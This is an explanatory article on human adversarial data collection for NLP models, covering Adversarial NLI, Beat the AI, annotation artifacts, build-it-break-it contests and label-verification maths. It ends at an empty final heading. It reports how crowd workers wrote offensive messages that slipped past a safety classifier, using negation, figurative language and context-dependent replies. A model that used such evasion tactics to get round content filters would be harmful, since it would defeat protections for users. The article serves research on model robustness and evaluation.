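# Training models on examples that people write to fool them

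## What is human adversarial data collection, and what was it meant to fix?

Human adversarial data collection is a method for building machine learning datasets in which people try to write inputs that a model gets wrong, seeing its answers as they work. Other people check that the model made a real mistake and that the question wasn't at fault. Developers then use the examples that pass this check to test models, to train the next one, or both. The method developed in natural language processing in the late 2010s, when new models matched human scores on the standard test sets but still failed on easy variations of the same tasks. Chatbot developers use a similar method called red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful or forbidden behaviour out of a system to find its weaknesses.

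A typical example comes from the dataset that Nie, Williams and colleagues built for *Adversarial NLI* (2019). The text is a Wikipedia passage that defines a melee weapon as one for direct hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons, which act at a distance. An annotator who was asked to write a sentence that the passage contradicts wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model classified the sentence as following from the passage, possibly because nearly every word of the sentence also occurs there. Two other people then judged the pair. One called it a contradiction, the other thought the passage left the matter open, and a third broke the tie in favour of contradiction. The example went into the dataset with the annotator's label, as a confirmed model error.

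### The basic loop

That example went through the first two steps of a four-step loop.

1. An annotator gets a text and access to a live model, the *model in the loop*. The annotator writes an example, sees the prediction at once, and tries again if the prediction is right.
2. Other people, the *verifiers*, judge what the correct label is.
3. Developers add the new examples to the training data and train a new model. They keep some examples back as a test.
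4. The new model replaces the old one, and annotators start attacking it.

A *round* is one trip through the loop. *Dynamic* collection uses a retrained model in each round, while *static* collection uses the same model throughout. In *standard collection*, the usual point of comparison, people do the same writing task with no model to attack.

An annotator who earns a bonus for every model error can earn it with a vague question or a wrong label, neither of which is evidence of a weakness in the model. The *fooling rate*, the share of written examples that the model gets wrong, is therefore most informative when verified, meaning that an error counts only if other people confirmed the intended label.

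### Two tasks and their scores

Much of the evidence comes from two tasks. In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a text, the *premise* or *context*, and a second sentence, the *hypothesis*. It decides whether the hypothesis follows from the text (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). The score is accuracy, and with three equally common labels a blind guess is right a third of the time. Some items require everyday knowledge as well as reading. Another item in Nie and colleagues' data pairs a news report of a biker who hit a lamppost with the hypothesis "The Lamppost was stationary." The model chose neutral, but the verifiers chose entailment because lampposts don't usually move.

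In extractive question answering, a model gets a passage and a question and marks the part of the passage that answers the question. The best-known dataset is *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which contains 107,785 question-answer pairs on 536 Wikipedia articles. One passage describes precipitation that "falls under gravity". The question is what causes precipitation to fall, and the correct answer is "gravity".

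Two scores are standard here. *Exact match* (EM) is the share of answers identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and articles. *F1* gives partial credit for overlapping words. If P is the share of the model's words that also occur in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the model's answer, then F1 = 2PR / (P + R). Suppose the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model selects "monsoon trough". The exact match score is 0, but P is 1 and R is 2/4 (ignoring "the"), so F1 is 67%. People often disagree about where an answer should start and end, which is largely why human answers on SQuAD scored 77.0% on exact match but 86.8% on F1.

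In an adversarial collection, the score also decides whether the annotator beat the model. *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) had annotators write a question and highlight the answer, then compared that span with the one the model marked. An F1 above 40% counted as a win for the model, so "New York City" was good enough when the annotator had marked "New York". RoBERTa, the strongest of the three models, had an F1 of 93.6% on SQuAD, but annotators still beat it 44% of the time. Some of those questions were bad. In the validation and test portions, at least one of three checkers could reproduce the annotator's answer for about 83% of the questions. Even allowing for that, the model did much worse against motivated people than on SQuAD.

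### Artifacts

One explanation for a gap like this is that the standard test sets are easier than they look. Crowd workers, who do small online tasks for small payments, write quickly and fall into habits. These habits leave patterns in the data that let a model predict the label without the skill the test is meant to measure. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) called these patterns *annotation artifacts* and found a simple way to expose them in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*.

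Gururangan and colleagues studied SNLI, a Stanford dataset of more than half a million premise-hypothesis pairs. For each premise, a photo caption, workers had written one sentence that follows from it, one that contradicts it and one that might be true. The researchers trained a basic word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone, even though nobody can tell whether a sentence follows from a text without seeing the text. The classifier got 67% right, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a successor with more varied sources, it got about 53%, compared with 35%.

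Workers left simple giveaways in the sentences they wrote. For contradictions, they used "nobody", "no" or "never", or wrote that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For entailments, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", or cut words, so entailed sentences tend to be short. For neutral sentences, they added a purpose. They may have learned some of this from the SNLI guidelines, where the sample premise has two dogs running through a field, the entailment is "There are animals outdoors", and the neutral sentence has puppies running "to catch a stick".

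Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar *hypothesis-only classifier* on ten datasets, and it clearly beat the majority guess on six. On one of them it also beat the best published result of any model, with 86.6% against 80.6%. Some of this accuracy may be legitimate. "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes" is true whatever the premise, and Poliak and colleagues allow that such background knowledge may be fair to use. Associating the word "nobody" with contradiction is not knowledge of that kind. Artifacts can also come from sources other than hurried workers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports high hypothesis-only accuracy on data that language models wrote.

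Models that are given the premise also seem to rely on the same cues. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into an easy part, which their premise-blind classifier got right, and a hard part, which it got wrong. The best of three strong NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part.

A model in the loop is meant to discourage these habits. If the model has learned that "not" signals contradiction, an annotator who writes a contradiction using "not" will probably fail to fool it, and has to write a contradiction without the word or an entailment with it. To check whether the old giveaways had gone, Nie and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only classifier on SNLI and MultiNLI. It scored 71.8% on SNLI but between 29% and 33% on their own three test sets, which is chance or a little below. The low scores are partly due to how the test sets were made, since they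 contain only examples that had fooled models with much the same training. When the classifier was also trained on the adversarial data, its scores rose to between 43% and 50%, so the new annotators had left some giveaways of their own.

### Computed attacks, filtering and active learning

In machine learning, "adversarial example" usually means an input altered by an algorithm, not one written by a person. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses the phrase for an existing input with a small, worst-case change that makes the model confidently wrong, such as a photograph with every pixel nudged slightly. The algorithm typically computes the change by following the model's gradients. Training on either kind of example can help. The altered photograph keeps its original label because it looks the same to a person, whereas an annotator writes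 a new input from scratch, so somebody has to check its label.

Adversarial filtering starts with existing examples and removes the easy ones. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) trained simple classifiers on many random portions of a dataset and counted how often they predicted each held-out example correctly. They then deleted the most predictable examples and repeated the process. Accuracy on SNLI fell from 92% to 62%. In this approach, the people who write the examples never interact with the model. Bartolo and colleagues use this to distinguish filtering from human adversarial data collection, because annotators who get live feedback can look for a model's weakness and then write examples that target it, while a filter can only select from existing examples. Some critics of human adversarial data collection, however, call both methods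 "filtering".

Active learning also pairs a model with a person, but the model selects unlabelled examples, often those on which its prediction is least certain, and the person labels them. *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Strubell and Hovy, 2022) describes the aim as high accuracy from fewer labels. Selecting by uncertainty will tend to miss examples on which the model is confident but wrong, which are the ones a human adversary looks for.

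### Two promises

*How to train your model dynamically using adversarial data* (2022), a tutorial from the AI platform Hugging Face, lists two separate benefits of adversarial data collection. People can use it to gauge how robust a model is, and the data may help to train a stronger one.

Adversarial data collection was meant to produce harder tests, and its design almost guarantees them. A test set made up of one model's verified errors gives that model a score of zero, and the model that annotators attacked in the first round of *Adversarial NLI* scored 0.0% on that round's test. Whether harder tests are also better is disputed. Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that collecting a model's failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark.

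A test item only needs to be hard and correctly labelled, but examples that meet this standard aren't guaranteed to make better training data, because a model learns whatever regularities run through the whole set, including accidental ones. Gururangan and colleagues give an example from SNLI, where "no" is a strong sign of contradiction. Removing every contradiction that contains the word would leave it mostly in neutral and entailed sentences, creating a new artifact that points the other way. The remaining examples would still be correct, and the set would be harder for a model that relied on the old cue, but a model trained on it could learn the reverse shortcut.

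Annotators who try to fool a model can also skew the data by avoiding whatever the model does well. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers either to try to fool a model or to write ordinary questions. In one development set, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 in the matching set of questions that had fooled BERT, a widely used language model. Kaushik and colleagues suspect that BERT was good at dates and that workers noticed. A model trained only on the questions that fooled BERT gets little practice with dates. Adding ordinary data should at least partly fix this, and Nie and colleagues trained on both.

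A related result comes from SWAG, a dataset of everyday situations with four possible continuations, which had been adversarially filtered to make it hard. After training on SWAG, BERT scored 86.7% on it. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) introduced a successor dataset with the same task. A BERT model trained on SWAG scored 34.6% on HellaSwag, where guessing gets 25%. Some of that drop is by design, since they had selected HellaSwag's wrong answers to fool BERT. Still, SWAG's difficulty for older models had not made it good training data for the task.

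*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) argues that collecting adversarial examples over many rounds might eventually produce data that covers most of what the task involves. As the model improves, old tricks stop working and annotators have to invent new ones. Only experiments can show whether annotators will do this.

### Three senses of "robust"

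Those experiments can seem to disagree because "robust" means different things in different papers.

Robustness can mean resistance to the same kind of attack the model was trained on. For example, a model trained on questions that fooled BERT is tested on other questions that fooled BERT. This is easy to measure, and it is the least demanding meaning because the training and test data share the same tricks and often the same writers. To guard against overlap in writers, Nie and colleagues reserved some annotators' work for the test set.

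"Robust" can mean robust *against new human attackers*. To measure this, people try to fool the retrained model with new examples, which gives a verified fooling rate. These attackers can adapt to the model, which a fixed test set can't do. The rate also depends on who the attackers are, how long they keep trying and how much they are paid for each error, so fooling rates from different projects are hard to compare.

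"Robust" can also mean robust on *out-of-distribution* tests, which are unrelated test sets whose examples come from a different source or method than the training data. Kaushik and colleagues used twelve existing question-answering datasets. Wallace and colleagues had experts write about a thousand NLI examples with no model in the loop. These differ less from the training data because they are based on the same ten passages.

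Kaushik and colleagues found that models trained on adversarial data usually did better on other adversarial question sets than models trained on ordinary data, but worse on most of the twelve unrelated question sets.

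## How did build-it-break-it contests become a way to train models?

Researchers developed the loop of attacking, checking and retraining in stages, roughly between 2011 and 2019. In the early projects, people looked for a system's mistakes to produce a score or a collection of errors. Researchers later began training models on what the attackers wrote. A 2019 study of offensive messages ran the whole loop several times and compared it with ordinary data collection, and the results were already mixed.

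### Paying people to find faults

The name and format come from computer security. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Ruef, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes three contests with 116 teams in all. Each contest had three phases of about two weeks each. Builders first wrote software to a published specification, such as programs for a bank and a cash machine that exchange messages an attacker on the network between them shouldn't be able to read or alter. Breakers then searched the source code for bugs and had to prove each one with a test case that a reference program passed and the builders' program failed. In the last phase, builders repaired their programs.

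Builders lost four times as many points for a security hole as for an ordinary error. Breakers who found the same bug shared the points, which gave them a reason to look for bugs that others would miss. The repair phase was mainly a way to count bugs. If one small fix made five failing tests pass, the five counted as a single bug. In one contest, 68 teams submitted 24,796 test cases, and the reference program automatically rejected 15,314 of them. No reference program can determine what a sentence means, so the language versions of the contest need people to check the labels.

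Paying the public to attack a classifier is an older idea. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) worked with classifiers that flag web pages containing hate speech or adult content so that advertisers can avoid them. Fewer than one page in a thousand contains hate speech, which makes the misses hard to find. Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time on pages with and without hate speech. Among 20,000 random pages, about 20 contain hate speech and the classifier misses one of them. Someone would have to search through the 20,000 pages to find it.

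Attenberg and colleagues needed several attempts to design a game that worked. At first, workers submitted web addresses and couldn't tell how well they were playing until other people judged the pages, which took minutes or hours. Showing the classifier's verdict immediately solved that problem, but workers then looked for the easy errors, harmless pages that the classifier had flagged. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The final design had a separate task for each kind of error and paid a bonus of up to 50 cents, which grew with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. Trusted judges confirmed the errors.

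The hate-speech classifier had mislabeled 27% of the pages that workers submitted against it. The usual quality check, which sampled pages evenly across the classifier's confidence levels, found errors in 9% of pages. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. The classifier had been completely confident in a quarter of the errors that workers found.

Attenberg and colleagues left open whether these errors could improve the classifiers, and warned that giving big mistakes too much weight in training can ruin a model. They did run a small test, training one new model on the cases that workers had found and another on cases from the quality check. Each did fairly well on further cases of its own kind and poorly on the other kind. This suggested that the workers had found whole areas of errors, not just isolated ones, but that training on those areas helped little with errors elsewhere.

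### Contests for language systems

*Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) adapted the security contest to language. Its "Language Edition" had two tasks. In one, systems decided whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. In the other, they read a sentence and a question about who did what, such as "Who beat someone?", and picked out the words that answered it.

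Builders trained their systems and released the systems' predictions on a set of ordinary sentences. Breakers studied these predictions and wrote test items, and the builders then ran their systems on the new items. Breakers therefore had some idea of what each system got wrong, but they couldn't see how it answered their own sentences while they were writing them.

Breakers also had to write *minimal pairs* by taking a sentence from a supplied set and changing one specific thing. For example, "I love this movie!" might become "I'm mad for this movie!" Both are positive, but a simple system may take "mad" as a sign of anger. A pair broke a system only if the system got exactly one of the two sentences right. In that case, the cause of the error is probably the part that changed, whereas if a system fails on both, the cause could be anything in the sentence.

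The breakers' score rewarded them for breaking good systems. For breaker *j*, it was

score(*j*) = (1/N) × Σ acc(*i*) × break(*i*, *j*) / |D(*j*)|

where N is the number of systems, acc(*i*) is system *i*'s accuracy on the ordinary sentences, |D(*j*)| is the number of pairs that the breaker submitted, and break(*i*, *j*) is how many of them broke system *i*. Suppose there are two systems, with accuracies of 80% and 60%, and a breaker submits 100 pairs. If 30 break the better system and 50 break the weaker one, the score is (0.8 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.50) / 2 = 0.27, or 27 on the contest's scale.

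The winning team, from Utrecht University, scored 31.2, and a team from Ohio State University scored 28.7. Both used their knowledge of linguistics, while a team that generated its pairs largely by algorithm scored 19.3. One Ohio State edit changed "a little too willing" to "just willing enough", which turned a complaint into mild praise, and all six sentiment systems missed the change. Each system broke on between 24% and 29% of all the breakers' pairs.

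Few people took part. Two outside teams built sentiment systems, and the organisers added three existing systems to give the breakers more to attack. No outside team entered a system for the question task, so its only breaker team attacked one that the organisers had supplied. Ettinger and colleagues thought builders might be reluctant to hand over work for others to break. They also found some of the breakers' labels questionable and recommended an outside check of labels in future.

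The Language Edition dropped the repair phase, so it produced a diagnosis and a small test set but no evidence on whether the attacks could improve a system. A later contest on checking claims against Wikipedia included repairs. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task*, report that only one team submitted a repaired system. Its average score on the attacks, weighted by how many of each breaker's examples were valid, rose from 32.9% to 36.6%. The team had also entered as a breaker and mostly repaired weaknesses that its own attacks had targeted, partly with hand-written arithmetic rules for dates. This small gain for a single system provides little evidence about training on other people's attacks.

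Organisers still use the format to test models. *PurpCode* (2025) describes an Amazon contest in which five university teams attacked the code-writing models of five other teams over three tournaments. Each attacking team had 200 conversations to probe a model before submitting its attacks.

### From breaking a model to teaching it

Paid crowd workers can supply a training set, which a few volunteer teams can't. *Mastering the Dungeon* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) turned the collection of training data into a competition called Mechanical Turker Descent. Workers taught a dragon in a text adventure to follow written commands. A typical example pairs "disarm the troll then hit it" with the actions "take rusty sword from troll" and "hit troll".

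Each of the five rounds had 30 workers and went as follows.

1. Every worker wrote at least ten examples in up to 40 minutes. After each one, the worker learned whether the current model already got it right.
2. The researchers trained a separate model for each worker, on that worker's examples plus a shared pool from earlier rounds.
3. They scored each model on the other workers' new examples and a shared test set. The workers with the best models won a bonus.
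4. They added everyone's examples to the shared data, and the next round began.

These rules discourage both trivial and impossible examples. A trivial example doesn't improve the worker's own model, and rivals can easily score a point on it. An impossible one may lower the rivals' scores, but the worker's own model has to train on it. In most adversarial data collection, by contrast, the annotator is rewarded when the current model fails, whether or not the next model can learn anything from the example.

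For comparison, other workers produced data by the standard method, with the same total pay but no competition. The model trained on the competitive data carried out 41.8% of test commands correctly, compared with 33.4% for the model trained on standard data. The difference came from the longer commands. On four-action commands, the model trained on competitive data scored 22.6% and the other scored 9.4%, while on single actions the model trained on standard data did slightly better.

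Seeing the model's answers explains only a small part of this. When Yang and colleagues kept the competition but hid the model's answers and capped the number of examples at ten, accuracy was 38.6%. Showing the answers raised it to 40.2%, and removing the cap raised it to 41.8%. Workers who competed without seeing the model's answers therefore produced more than half of the total gain. The researchers repeated the training ten times but collected each dataset only once, so the smaller gains could also be due to differences between the groups of workers.

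Writers can also see more than whether the model was right. In *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) gave trivia experts a writing tool that showed a model's top five guesses and highlighted the words that most influenced those guesses. The experts wrote questions for Quizbowl, a competition in which the clues get easier as the question goes on and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer.

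In one worked example, the answer is the composer Johannes Brahms. The writer's first clue names Karl Ferdinand Pohl, and the model answers correctly almost at once. Pohl's name appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page, so the writer replaces it with his job, archivist of a Vienna music society, and the model switches to Chopin. A later clue mentions "Variations on a Theme by Haydn", and the model answers correctly again. The writer then translates the title into German, and the model gets it wrong.

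In this way, 115 writers produced 1,213 questions. To check that the questions were fair, Wallace and colleagues read 60 of them to human players, mixed with 60 ordinary ones. The players got 89.7% of the adversarial questions right and 84.2% of the ordinary ones, and answered the adversarial ones earlier. Models did much worse on the adversarial questions. A system that had beaten a team of experts 475–200 on ordinary questions lost 300–30 to a comparable team on questions written to fool a different model.

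Questions that people wrote to fool a search-based system, which matches clues to existing text, also fooled neural networks, but questions written to fool a neural network barely lowered the search-based system's accuracy. Wallace and colleagues published the questions as a test and didn't train models on them.

### Running the whole loop on offensive messages

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) set out to build a classifier that recognises offensive messages even when people try to get around it. They used crowd workers as breakers and retrained the model after each round. Most usefully, they also collected a matching set of ordinary data.

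Their starting model, A0, was a BERT classifier trained on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, roughly a tenth of them offensive. Workers tried to write messages that they considered offensive but that A0 would classify as safe. The guideline was whether a message would be "ok to send in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online." Workers had two tries to earn each point and could earn up to five points per session, though the points had no cash value.

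After collecting 1,000 successful messages, Dinan and colleagues trained a new model, A1, on 800 of them plus the Wikipedia comments. They kept 100 for validation and 100 for testing, and split the later rounds the same way. In round 2, a message had to get past both A0 and A1. In round 3, it had to get past A0 and A2, the model trained on the first two rounds. They then added the third round's messages to train A3. For every offensive message, they added nine safe ones from a collection of friendly chats. Two people checked each safe message.

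For the standard set, other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages without trying to fool a model, and the researchers trained S1, S2 and S3 on them in the same way. A3 and S3 therefore had equal amounts of training data but differed in how people wrote it.

The scores below are F1 for the offensive class. F1 combines precision and recall with the same formula as in question answering. Here, precision is the share of flagged messages that are offensive, and recall is the share of offensive messages that the model flags.

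| Test set | A0 | S3 | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 |
| Standard, all | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 83.7 |
| Adversarial, round 1 | 0.0 | 68.6 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| Adversarial, round 2 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 0.0 | 64.4 | 62.1 |
| Adversarial, round 3 | 0.0 | 13.7 | 32.1 | 0.0 | 59.9 |
| Adversarial, all | 0.0 | 41.8 | 40.6 | 55.5 | 67.6 |

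All the zeros are by design, as they are for the attacked model in *Adversarial NLI*. A0 had passed every adversarial message as safe, A1 had passed every one in round 2, and A2 had passed every one in round 3. The zeros for A1 and A2 also lower their scores in the last row. A0 caught 58% of the offensive messages in the standard test, so the zeros don't mean that the models were useless. The fair comparison is between S3 and A3, because workers hadn't selected any of the adversarial messages for getting past either model.

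On the adversarial messages, A3 outscores S3 by 67.6 to 41.8, and its lead grows with each round. In the round 3 test, A3 caught 50 of the 100 offensive messages, while S3 caught 8. But A3 had trained on messages collected the same way, so this is the least demanding test of its robustness.

A3 does worse on the other two tests because it raises more false alarms. It scores 83.7 on the standard messages, against 88.0 for S3, and 78.0 on the Wikipedia comments, against 83.3 for A0. The standard test contains 300 offensive and 2,700 safe messages, and the reported precision and recall imply that A3 caught 275 of the offensive ones and S3 caught 256. But A3 also flagged 82 safe messages, compared with 26 for S3, so it was more likely to flag messages of both kinds. Whether catching more offensive messages justifies the extra false alarms depends on how much harm a false alarm does.

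Each model did best on the kind of data it had trained on. The study had no test data of a kind that neither had trained on, so it can't show which model would do better on offensive messages from other sources.

The table also contains a hint that retraining moved some of the weak spots. A1 caught 22 of the 100 offensive messages in the round 3 test, and A2 missed all 22 despite having trained on more data. Some of this would happen with any two models, because workers had selected messages that fooled A2, not A1. Still, some messages that worked in round 3 would have failed a round earlier.

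The workers' results against each new model are better evidence of progress. Their average score fell from 4.56 out of 5 in round 1 to 2.56 in round 2 and 1.6 in round 3. The share of messages that got through fell from 74% to 31% and then 18%. The extra requirement to beat A0 hardly mattered, since fewer than 1% of attempts failed because of A0 alone. These results show robustness against new human attackers, but no workers attacked S3, so it's unclear how much of the improvement would also have come from ordinary data.

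### How the attacks changed

The workers also adapted. In the standard set, 18.2% of the offensive messages contained a word from a list of obscenities. That share fell to 2.6%, 1.5% and then 1.2% over the three adversarial rounds. The word "not" appeared in 2.8% of the standard messages and 9.8% of those in round 3.

Dinan and colleagues also had people label 100 standard messages and 100 from the first adversarial round, without knowing which were which. Negation appeared in 12% of the standard messages and 23% of the adversarial ones. Figurative language rose from 11% to 19%, and messages that required knowledge of the world from 8% to 14%. One adversarial message used the phrase "snakes hiding in the grass", which contains no offensive word. Bullying fell from 60% to 28%, while attacks on protected groups rose from 16% to 25%.

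Dinan and colleagues then showed the workers part of a friendly conversation and asked for an offensive reply that would get past A0 and A3. The average score rose from 1.6 to 2.89, although A3 was the strongest model so far. (The paper's appendix gives a success rate of 77% per message, which is hard to reconcile with that score.) The messages no longer had to be offensive on their own. In one conversation, a person mentions working at a gas station, and the worker replies, "i need to follow my dream to not work in a gas station". Three rounds of training on single messages had done little to prepare A3 for such replies.

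The researchers collected 3,000 such replies and trained again. A BERT model given only the reply reached an F1 of 59.0. When it was also given the conversation, with a marker separating the two, it reached 66.4. Adding the conversation lowered the score of a much simpler model that averages word vectors from 37.1 to 23.6, probably because averaging mixes the reply with everything before it.

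## How does a multi-round collection work, step by step?

Dinan and colleagues added 1,000 offensive messages to their data in each round. *Adversarial NLI* applied the same loop to a harder task and collected far more data, 169,265 examples over three rounds. It also records what happened at each step, which makes it a good example of how such a collection works and where it can go wrong.

### Writing an example

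The annotator gets a passage and a *target label*, and has to write a hypothesis that fits the label. Nie and colleagues described the three labels in everyday words, asking for a hypothesis that was "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or neither, given the passage. Because the label is chosen before the annotator writes, the software can immediately compare that label with the model's prediction. If annotators wrote whatever they liked, somebody would have to work out the right answer before anyone knew whether the model had made a mistake.

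After each try, the annotator sees the model's probability for each of the three labels. Suppose the target is contradiction, and rewording the hypothesis lowers the model's probability for contradiction from 95% to 60%. The model still picks the right label, but the annotator knows that the change helped. The job ends when the model gets a hypothesis wrong or the tries run out. Annotators had five tries in the first round and ten in the later ones.

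An annotator who fools the system also writes down why the label is right and why the system probably found the sentence difficult. In one case, the passage reported the assassination of a Mexican newspaper editor, and the annotator wrote "Another individual laid waste to Roberto Javier Mora Garcia." That follows from the passage, but BERT chose neutral. The annotator suggested that the system didn't recognise the phrase "laid waste". This may well be right, but it was a guess, because the annotator had seen only the probabilities the system gave the three labels.

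Annotators earned a standard rate, plus a bonus for each model error that other people confirmed. Nie and colleagues raised the pay in later rounds because the task got harder.

### Checking an example and filing it

Two verifiers judge every apparent model error. If both choose the annotator's label, the error is confirmed. If only one does, a third verifier breaks the tie. The result determines where the example goes.

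| What happened | Where the example goes |
|---|---|
| The model was right | Training set only, with no check of the label |
| The model was wrong and two verifiers agreed with the annotator | Training, development or test set |
| The model was wrong and two verifiers agreed on another label | Training set only |
| The model was wrong and the verifiers reached no agreement | Nowhere (discarded) |

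The development and test sets therefore contain only confirmed model errors. The test sets also have equal numbers of each label and include examples from some annotators who wrote none of the training data.

The training set is much less adversarial than its name suggests, because it includes every failed attempt to fool the model. The published counts and error rates imply that only 6% or 7% of its 162,865 examples are confirmed model errors. The model had already got at least 85% of the examples right. These can still be useful, because people wrote them to be difficult. But nobody checked their labels, so if an annotator and the model made the same mistake, it went into the training data.

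### The three rounds

In round 1, annotators tried to fool a BERT model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. The passages came from Wikipedia and were 250 to 600 characters long.

For round 2, Nie and colleagues switched to RoBERTa, a stronger model. They trained it on the same two datasets as before, plus the round 1 data and a version of FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia. They also trained several copies from different random seeds. The software picked one at random for each turn, so an annotator who found a quirk in one copy couldn't rely on getting that copy again.

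Round 3 used a new set of RoBERTa copies that had also trained on the round 2 data. This time the passages came from several kinds of text, including news, fiction, how-to guides and transcripts of trials and presidential debates.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under attack | BERT | RoBERTa ensemble | RoBERTa ensemble |
| Passages | 2,080, Wikipedia | 2,694, Wikipedia | 6,002, mixed sources |
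| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Development / test examples | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,200 / 1,200 |
| Tries per confirmed error, mean / median | 3.4 / 2 | 6.4 / 4 | 6.4 / 4 |
| Apparent errors (unverified fooling rate) | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% |
| Confirmed errors (verified fooling rate) | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% |
| Share of apparent errors that failed the check | 38% | 51% | 51% |

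The last row is calculated from the two above it. In round 1, for example, 18.33 of every 29.68 apparent errors passed the check, or 62%, so 38% failed. By round 2, more than half of the apparent errors failed the check.

### Why label checks matter more as models improve

The share of bad examples among the apparent errors can rise even if annotators are as careful as before.

Suppose that annotators mislabel 5% of their examples, and that every mislabelled example counts as a model error. Out of 1,000 examples, 50 are mislabelled and 950 are fine. A model with 90% accuracy on the good examples gets 95 of them wrong, so there are 145 apparent errors, and 50 of them (34%) are really label errors. A model with 99% accuracy gets only 9.5 of the good examples wrong. There are now 59.5 apparent errors, and the same 50 bad labels make up 84% of them. In general, if *m* is the share of mislabelled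 examples and *a* is the model's accuracy on the rest,

share of apparent errors that are label errors = *m* / (*m* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *a*))

As *a* approaches 1, the second term in the denominator approaches 0 and the share approaches 100%. Without a check, a collection that keeps only the model's failures will end up collecting annotators' mistakes.

The project's own numbers fit this account. Per 1,000 examples written, confirmed errors fell from 183 in round 1 to 81 in round 2, a drop of more than half. Apparent errors that failed the check fell only from about 114 to 85. The annotators' failures didn't get more common, but the model's real ones got rarer much faster. (An example that fails the check isn't always mislabelled. Some are just unclear, which is one reason why the project's numbers are higher than a 5% mislabelling rate would suggest.)

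Wallace and colleagues checked all of their examples, not just the model's errors, and discarded adversarial examples only slightly more often than examples written with no model in the loop. So people who try to fool a model don't seem to be much sloppier than other writers. Most of the concentration of bad examples probably comes from selecting the ones the model got wrong.

The same thing happens on ordinary tests once models do well on them. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) rechecked parts of fifteen older benchmarks on which leading models scored close to the maximum. On most of these benchmarks, bad labels and badly written questions accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. One maths problem began with "You had 14 bags" and then asked how many bags there were, but the official answer was 2. Some of the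 other failures were real, including a simple question about a pen, a cup of coffee and some ink that most of the models got wrong.

A model's apparent errors are especially suspect when it is confident. With a strong model and no judges, a bonus for confident errors like the one in *Beat the Machine* would mostly reward wrong labels. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) examined cases in which language models disagreed with the existing label with more than 95% confidence, and found that the label was wrong in over two-thirds of them. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) read 40 MultiNLI "errors" by a large Llama model and found some ambiguity in every one.

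Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) reach a similar conclusion mathematically in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*. They model the loop as repeatedly mixing the original data with the examples the latest model gets wrong. If some labels are wrong, the mixture comes to "concentrate on mislabeled instances" and stops representing the task. This harms training as well as testing, because the next model learns from the bad labels.

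Nie and colleagues' check seems to have removed most of the bad examples. For *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020), a linguist spent several hundred hours rereading all 3,200 development examples. The linguist disagreed with the confirmed label in 3.3% of cases in round 1, 2.5% in round 2 and 2.2% in round 3, and found about another 3% ambiguous. These rates reflect only one person's judgement, but they are far below the 38% to 51% of apparent errors that failed the check.

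Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was between 0.68 and 0.72 for the annotator and the first two verifiers on the development and test sets, compared with 0.70 on SNLI. These sets include only examples on which at least one of the two verifiers agreed with the annotator, which raises kappa and makes the comparison with SNLI less useful.

The check also has limits that more verifiers wouldn't fix. Verifiers can confirm that ordinary readers agree on a label, but they can't settle which reading is right. In one example, the passage says that a man called Greg answered a survey and gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing, and the hypothesis says that he gave *some* of it. The annotator and both verifiers called this a contradiction, so the model's answer, entailment, counted as an error. Their label is reasonable because "some" suggests "not all" in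 ordinary conversation. In logic, though, anyone who gave all of it also gave some of it, so the model's answer is correct.

Other labels go out of date. One hypothesis states that the horror film *Toolbox Murders* is "both 41 years old and 15 years old", because the original came out in 1978 and a remake in 2004. Two verifiers confirmed this as entailment in 2019. By 2026 the films are 48 and 22 years old, so a model that correctly chooses contradiction is marked wrong.

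### What training on the data achieved

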